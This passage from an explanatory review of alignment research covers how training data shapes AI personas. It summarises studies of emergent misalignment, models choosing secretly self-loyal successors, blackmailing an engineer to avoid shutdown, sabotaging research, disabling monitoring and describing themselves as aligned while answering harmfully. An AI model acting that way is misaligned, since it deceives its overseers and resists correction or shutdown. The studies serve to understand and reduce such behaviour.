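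The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it a choice between two actions. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action, before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. For the last column, the prompt also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

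| Text about AI in pretraining | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs, only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Extra documents about good AIs, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Extra documents about good AIs, only at the end | 1% | 9% |

The good documents had a large, lasting effect. Before chat training, they reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% even on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

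The rise from 45% to 51% is much less convincing. A model that guesses between two options will choose the misaligned one half the time, so 51% could mean that the model had no preference. On the questions without matching documents, adding bad documents throughout pretraining made no difference. Adding them at the end raised the rate to 74%, which is better evidence that descriptions of bad AIs can make a model choose badly. It also raised the rate on the unmatched questions, to 68%.

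Contrary to the hypothesis, the model that had received bad documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices after chat training than the model given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress, as Li and colleagues found for toxic language. That cannot fully explain the result, because the model's misalignment had already begun to fall late in pretraining, while it was still receiving bad documents at the same rate. Chance may also have contributed, since there was only one training run for each mixture.

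The good documents seem to have changed a fairly specific set of choices. They made little difference to the models' scores for broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. They also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning on harmful data. If the documents had given the Assistant a thoroughly good character, the models would probably have been more resistant to that fine-tuning.

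Results from small models choosing between two options may also not hold for larger models in real use. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, training on aligned or misaligned documents led to about the same scores in realistic tests. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning after pretraining, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

### Stories about the Assistant

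Anthropic has since used documents and fiction to train Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the pretrained models they were built from. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models. In one test, Claude acts as an agent in a fictional company and can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

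They suspected that Claude treated such a test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model was much more likely to misbehave when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if chat training had improved a character called Claude more than it had improved the model's general idea of an AI.

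The researchers therefore trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories that described an AI's reasoning and emotions reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the earlier documents alone. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations unrelated to blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning.

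Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on about 10,000 conversations in which the Assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced average misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the Assistant's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. Training a model on examples of good behaviour evidently does not always change its character much, and including the reasons for that behaviour can matter more.

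Documents taught models facts about Claude's values better than conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues turned documents into exchanges in which a user asked about Claude's values and the Assistant replied with the same information. Models trained on these exchanges recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more. The researchers suggest that a model may learn an unfamiliar statement in a document as a fact about the world, but learn from the same statement in a reply that the Assistant invents things. Documents had a smaller and less consistent advantage on open-ended questions about values.

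A model can know what Claude is like without being like Claude. After training on the documents, models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A simple version of the hypothesis, in which any statement about the Assistant becomes part of its persona, predicts no such gap.

Experiments with stories also produced conflicting results. Tice and colleagues added friendly AIs to classic fiction, for instance giving Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion. Although these stories contained about 880 million tokens, they reduced misaligned choices far less than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Most of the text concerned plot and scenery, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to generalize from a kind companion in a story to a decision about its own successor. Anthropic's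 stories explained the character's reasoning, and the researchers combined them with documents about Claude's principles. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

Anthropic's experiment doesn't show which aspect of the stories matters. The basic comparison was with a model that wasn't trained on the documents at all, so it doesn't rule out some benefit from fiction in general. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as their stories about psychological health.

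Negative descriptions of AI can also supply material for a character without making that character the model's default. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal that it should not reveal, and let the model fill in the goal. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded such a goal, so the model probably drew on stories and essays about AI. But the opening had already given the Assistant a secret to hide, so the completion is weak evidence about what Claude wants when nobody suggests that it has a secret goal.

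### Junk text that says nothing about the Assistant

A study of social-media posts is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four chat models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on Twitter posts. "Junk" posts were short and very popular, while control posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. They then trained the models on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers to restore their ability to chat.

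The models changed in many ways even though the posts were not about AI assistants. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for Llama 3 8B. Lower scores are better except on the science questions.

| Measure | No posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |

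About half of the rise in psychopathy also occurred with the control posts, so much of it came from the extra training rather than from junk specifically. Each question on the personality test has four options, two of which count as high in the trait, so random answers would score about 50. A model that had partly lost its usual way of answering would therefore appear more psychopathic without having become so. The score of 75.7 is too high to come from random answers alone. But the effect did not grow steadily with the amount of junk. A model trained on a half-and-half mixture scored 29.4, lower than the one trained on control posts.

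The form of the posts seems to explain much of the change in safety. When Xing and colleagues separated length from popularity, short posts raised the risk on harmful requests by 28.6 points more than long ones, while popular posts raised it by only 6.4 points more than unpopular ones. When they instead defined junk by its content, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, the risk on the same test was 84.4 after junk and 83.8 after better posts, though a second safety test showed a larger gap.

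Junk posts also led Llama 3 8B to skip steps in its reasoning. On most of the science questions it got wrong, it answered without reasoning first. Popular posts lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones, while short posts lowered it by 10 points compared with long ones, so a habit of writing briefly cannot be the whole explanation. A model that has learned to skip steps might also skip the step where it would normally refuse. On this account, the posts weakened habits that made up part of the Assistant rather than leading the model to treat the Assistant as malicious.

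The damage was hard to undo. Even after training on 50,000 instructions, ten times the original number, the risk on harmful requests was still 17.4 points worse than before. So text about other things can do more than add knowledge. It may matter that these were finished chat models, with an Assistant that further training could disrupt. Ordinary pretraining comes before the Assistant exists, and the chat training that follows can build new habits.

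A better version of the hypothesis would therefore separate two effects. Text that describes the Assistant can change what sort of character a model portrays. Training on any text after the Assistant has formed can make the model worse at portraying that character. This version explains more but is harder to refute, because researchers could attribute almost any unexpected change to the second effect. To tell the effects apart, they would need to check whether a model had become consistently worse in one direction or only less reliable.

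### Identification with a character

People also respond more to some characters than to others. Identification means seeing a character as like oneself, or imagining oneself in the character's place. In Huesmann and colleagues' study of childhood television, children who identified with aggressive characters were more aggressive as adults. In Bandura's experiment, boys who had watched a man attack the doll copied far more physical attacks than girls who had watched him. The gap was much smaller among children who had seen no adult, so the boys' greater readiness to hit things cannot explain all of it. The boys may have seen the man as more like themselves, or both groups may have thought hitting was something men do.

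A document about AI assistants may have a similar advantage over a story about a knife fight, since it is about the kind of character the model will later play. Perhaps the closest parallel is the sabotage test, where the model behaved better when Claude's name made the character in the story recognisable as the one it had learned to be.

A child who identifies with a film villain already has a life of his own to compare with the villain's. He can enjoy the character, notice that he would never hurt his sister, and leave the cinema largely unchanged. A model in pretraining has no established Assistant character to compare with the descriptions of AI systems it reads, and developers later build the Assistant partly from those descriptions. For a child, the closest equivalent might be hearing for years, from people he has no reason to doubt, what sort of boy he is and how boys like him behave.

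## Whether the changed model is one coherent character

If harmful training gives a model a single new character, then how it acts, how it describes itself and what it treats as true should all change together. Researchers have tested each of these.

### Models that behave badly and call themselves aligned

Early evidence suggested that misaligned models describe themselves fairly accurately. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 15 models, including original models, misaligned models and models realigned by further training. Models that gave more harmful answers generally rated themselves as more harmful (a rank correlation of 0.79).

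Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko then compared different kinds of harmful training in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each copy 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a clearly aligned AI system and one of a clearly misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more. They also asked 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, ten times each.

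| Harmful training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The researchers call the first group "coherent" and the other three models "inverted", because those three always identified with the aligned system while giving harmful answers.

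The last column makes the models look worse than they usually are, since one bad answer in ten is enough to count. If a model answers harmfully with probability q each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

With q at 10%, this is 65%. The insecure-code model may therefore have behaved well most of the time, in which case choosing the aligned description was not much of a mistake. This explanation is weaker for the security and legal models. They would need harmful rates of about 30% and 22% even if every question were equally risky, and higher average rates if the risk varied between questions. The coherent models need only about 20% to reach their figures, so the amount of bad behaviour does not explain why some models describe themselves as misaligned and others don't.

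The inverted models' self-image had changed a little. They rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. This helps reconcile the result with the earlier correlation, because harmfulness and self-ratings can rise together across a mix of original and misaligned models even if self-ratings are a poor guide to which misaligned model is worse.

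A second test measured how well the models recognised their own answers. Each model was shown one of its own answers and one from the original Qwen, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to produce. The model trained on bad financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The model trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own harmful ones only 14% of the time.

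This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the alternative was always the opposite of the real answer in harmfulness. A model that always picked the more harmful text would appear to recognise its harmful answers and disown its harmless ones. Like the pairs of descriptions, the test may therefore measure which kind of AI the model says it is. The pattern does hold in more than one model family. In Llama 3.1 70B, the coherent models chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time, and the inverted models chose the aligned one 86% to 99% of the time.

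Weckauff and colleagues also looked for the split inside the models. They used the same kind of subtraction that produces persona vectors, and found one direction for harmful behaviour and another for whether the model rated itself as misaligned. The cosine similarity between the two was close to zero, so moving a model along one direction would hardly move it along the other.

They suggest that this is why a model can behave badly without admitting it. But the directions were nearly perpendicular in the coherent models too, so the separation cannot explain why only some models are inverted. The separation is also unsurprising, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and these two came from very different tasks. The finding does suggest that behaviour and self-description need not change together, even in models where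 they do.

A coherent villain could also produce the inverted pattern by lying. A character who hides security holes in code might well claim to be a safe and honest assistant. The persona selection model can therefore explain both a model that describes itself as misaligned and one that denies it, since a villain may be either frank or careful. To tell a lie from a mistaken self-image, researchers would need to measure what the model treats as true when it describes itself.

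### What happens to the other characters

A model that has only replaced its Assistant character with a villain should still be able to play other characters as before. One of the 100 personas in the questionnaire that Costa and Vicente used is a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. When the model plays this guide, exposure to insecure code should not change its answers about children's respect for authority.

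The researchers asked each persona 30 moral questions, ten times each, in four model families. They kept the randomness of sampling very low, so a stable character should have given nearly the same rating every time. They measured

repeatability = 1 / average standard deviation of the repeated ratings

After training on insecure code, repeatability fell by 75% on average, meaning that the typical spread of repeated ratings became about four times as large. After training on secure code, it fell by 60%, and the spread became about two and a half times as large. Most of the loss therefore also occurs with harmless training, and only the rest can be due to the harmful content.

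The harmful training made large reversals more common. In 109 of 3,000 cases with GPT-4o, the same persona's highest and lowest ratings for the same question differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5. This happened in 2 cases after training on secure code and never in the original model.

GPT-4o's answers also became more extreme after training on insecure code, but on the moral questionnaire, training on secure code had much of the same effect. The two kinds of training differed more on a personality questionnaire, where the share of extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after insecure code but fell to 27% after secure code.

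A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. None of the four families became detectably worse at a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Even after training on insecure code, GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had to look up a number in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format.

These results are hard to explain by selection alone, because the prompt had already selected the persona and the training still changed how the model played it. They also don't look like the work of a well-formed new self behind every role, since such a self should answer the same question the same way each time. Costa and Vicente tested more directly whether the changed model resembles a villain by asking the original models to play toxic characters. Those characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, whereas most of the models trained on insecure code, when given no character to play, gave high ratings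 to almost every moral concern. At least on this questionnaire, the changed Assistant doesn't resemble the villains that the original models can play.

Differences between the personas' average ratings grew by 70% on average across the four families, so the word "collapse" can mislead if it suggests that the personas became alike. For example, two personas that used to answer 2 and 3 might now give more extreme answers of 0 and 5, which would make them cruder but further apart.

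Evidence from inside the models is thinner. Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B as it processed instructions to play 1,000 different personas, and calculated how many directions the personas effectively varied along:

effective dimensions = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Four directions with equal variance give 4, but if one has nine times the variance of each of the others, the result is 1.7. After training on insecure code, the figure in the model's final layer was 10.5% lower than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two trained models differed by only about half a percentage point, and each type of code had only one training run. A separate, informal analysis of smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models found that the number of effective dimensions rose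 after fine-tuning, whether or not the data were harmful. So the questionnaires are better evidence of damage to the personas than the geometry is.

### Asking a model who it is

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler question, "Who are you?" They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on harmful data or unpopular tastes in art and music, then asked each model the question 100 times. They checked whether the answers named the right model or developer, and grouped answers that meant roughly the same thing. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer, while most of the fine-tuned models gave many, often without naming the right developer.

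GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception and mostly still identified itself correctly. But when the researchers told it to answer inside a Python string, its answers about its identity became inconsistent too. How it identified itself therefore depended on a cue, as misalignment did in other models trained on such code.

Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises the old character more than it installs a new one. This seems to conflict with the results for the coherent models, which identified with the misaligned AI almost every time, even though some of them used the same Qwen model and similar training data. Both findings could hold because the questions differ. A model needs only a consistent moral leaning to choose between a good and a bad description, and it could have that leaning without a settled name and origin to give when asked "Who are you?"

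In another test, models saw two summaries of an article, one their own and one by Claude, and had to recognise their own. After harmful fine-tuning, accuracy fell to about chance in all but one case. Training Qwen on bad medical advice made it worse at recognising its summaries but better at counting words, so the drop was not just a general decline in ability.

To find out whether a confused identity contributes to misalignment, Tagade and colleagues trained models to label summaries as their own at random. Combining this training with harmful fine-tuning, in either order, made Qwen and Seed more misaligned than harmful fine-tuning alone. But the cause may have been wrong labels rather than a confused identity. About half of the labels were wrong, and Wang and colleagues had found that training on wrong answers in many subjects makes models misbehave broadly. A fairer comparison would use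 random labels for something unrelated to identity, such as which summary is longer.

Another of their experiments is hard to fit into the same account. Qwen's default system prompt identifies it as Qwen. When the researchers removed this prompt during harmful fine-tuning, misalignment fell on all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. Tagade and colleagues take this to mean that harmful training needs a coherent character to act on. Conditional misalignment offers a simpler explanation. If every test included the prompt, it was a cue from the harmful training only for models trained with it.

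### Playing Darwin and becoming misaligned

A model can also say things without treating them as true. When it plays Charles Darwin, it may state that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a nonexistent substance that many 19th-century physicists believed in. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether models treat such statements as true beyond the role.

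The researchers used truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how much the scores of false claims rose after different kinds of training.

The roles were ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For ordinary role-play training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, which starts from a written description of a character's values and outlook. The model learns to prefer answers that fit the description, then trains on reflections it writes as the character. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment by training on bad medical advice.

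The researchers ran two further tests of the model's behaviour. In the first, they presented a false claim as something the model had said and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
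|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In ordinary role-play, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time but usually backed down when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. By contrast, the misaligned model stood by false claims more often than true ones (56% compared with 35%). The difference between the two kinds of model remained even when the role-play models were given as much training as the misaligned ones.

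The table overstates the contrast in truth scores because the rows use different claims. The role-play figures average over all the false claims a historical person would have believed. The 0.28 figure comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the scores for these claims moved the most. Scores for neutral falsehoods hardly moved. Even 0.28 is little more than a quarter of the distance between a typical falsehood and a typical truth. The model's view of certain moral and historical matters changed, but its grasp of ordinary facts stayed much the same.

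It is also unclear what the probes measure. A higher score might mean that the model finds a claim more plausible, or more likely to appear in the text, without believing it in any stronger sense. The scores are somewhat related to behaviour, since role-playing models stood by a claim about 7% of the time when its score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

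However, Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction for truth and falsehood depends on the persona a model has adopted, according to *Where is the Mind?* by the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin. If this were true of every role, playing Darwin should have changed the scores much more than it did. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that many roles are shallow performances by a deeper persona, usually the Assistant. They cite an experiment in which the Assistant still refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model in which the researchers had induced Voldemort more deeply did not.

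On this view, an instruction to play Darwin changes only the role being played, while emergent misalignment changes the underlying character that plays it. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly suggest that role-play selects a character the model already has, while harmful training partly reshapes its view of the world. This is the best evidence so far for a change in something like a self. Oddly, though, their misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions. If a new character had taken over, it rarely appeared unless the researchers gave the model a claim to defend.

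### Strengthening the character first

If harmful training works by displacing the Assistant's character, a model with a more firmly established character should resist it. Researchers tested this with 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each given a different character through Open Character Training. The characters included good, humorous, mathematical and sarcastic ones, and one that enjoyed causing harm in subtle ways. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on bad financial, medical or sports advice.

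Without character training, the model gave seriously misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. Every trained character lowered this rate, to between 4.4% for the humorous one and 6.0% for the malicious one. The malicious character gave 72 such answers out of 1,200 instead of 84, a difference that could easily be chance. Its training had also taught it to hide its intentions, so the judge may have missed some of the harm. Even so, if harmful training worked simply by bringing out a villain, a character that already enjoyed harm should have been easier to corrupt, and there was no sign of this.

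When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, most characters again protected the model, but the sarcastic one made it more vulnerable. After harmful training, the sarcastic version's average alignment score was 65.9 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for the version without character training. The sarcastic character had protected Qwen. Obviously bad advice can be read as sarcasm, and several of the persona features that control misalignment in GPT-4o are related to sarcasm. This may explain the result for Llama, but not why the same character protected Qwen.

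The experiment did not include a control model given the same amount of training on neutral material. Any extra training might make a model harder to change afterwards, whether or not it strengthens a character. Tagade and colleagues came closer to including this control. Before fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, they trained it to recognise its own summaries, to give correct financial or medical advice, or to answer general knowledge questions. All four kinds of training reduced average misalignment, so part of the protection does not depend on character.

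Only self-recognition training improved all four measures, which included tests of whether the model would disable monitoring or frame a colleague. In Qwen, training first on correct financial or medical advice worsened the later damage from risky financial advice. Self-recognition training never did much harm, although it wasn't always the best protection.

The same training had less of an advantage over the other kinds when used as a repair. After GPT-4.1 was trained on the unpopular tastes, all four kinds reduced its average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Training on general knowledge questions could evidently restore the Assistant without teaching the model anything about its identity.

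Character training probably protects a model against harmful training by giving it practice at behaving consistently in many situations. Tice and colleagues trained models on documents about good AIs, which did not protect them from later harmful training. Those documents described how an AI behaves but gave the Assistant no such practice. The comparison is loose because the models, the harmful data and the stage of training all differed.

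### How much coherence a self requires

Requiring a self to describe itself accurately would be too strict, since people often fail to. Mischel and Shoda's students, for example, were poor judges of how consistent they were across situations. Someone who thinks he is generous but never pays for a round of drinks still has a character, and his friends may know it better than he does.

By this standard, the inverted models do not disprove a unified self. They described themselves wrongly but consistently, as a sincerely self-deceived person does. Many changed models did not give stable answers at all, which is a better reason for doubt. Even a vain or hypocritical person will usually give the same name twice, and someone asked to imagine a tour guide's opinion of authority will seldom move from one end of the scale to the other between attempts.

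*Where is the Mind?* discusses a more forgiving standard, under which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing a coherent set of them to it predicts its behaviour well. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice meet this standard reasonably well, because "it is malicious" predicts both their answers and how they describe themselves. For a model trained on bad legal advice, "it is malicious" predicts many of its answers but not how it describes itself, unless we add that it is also a liar. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the "evil" persona is a real and stable profile, partly because different harmful datasets seem to lead to it and because models that have entered it during a conversation are hard to steer back. The inverted models, however, suggest that training can produce the harmful behaviour without the rest of the profile.

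Being coherent at one time is also different from remaining the same individual through a change. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a 19th-century railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would still count him as the same person because he kept his body and memories. A model whose persona changes partway through a conversation also keeps its internal record of what came before. A fine-tuned model has no such record of the earlier Assistant's conversations, so continuity can't make up for incoherence in the same way.

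A person who is confronted with what he has done may also change his mind about himself. Weckauff and colleagues tried something similar by showing each model its own answer and asking how harmful an independent evaluator would find it. All the models underestimated the harmfulness of their harmful answers and overestimated that of their harmless ones, and the coherent and inverted models were about equally inaccurate. They were only slightly more accurate after seeing the answer than when they predicted the rating in advance. The models may simply have guessed near the middle of the scale. If so, even those that readily called themselves misaligned had little idea which of their answers were harmful.
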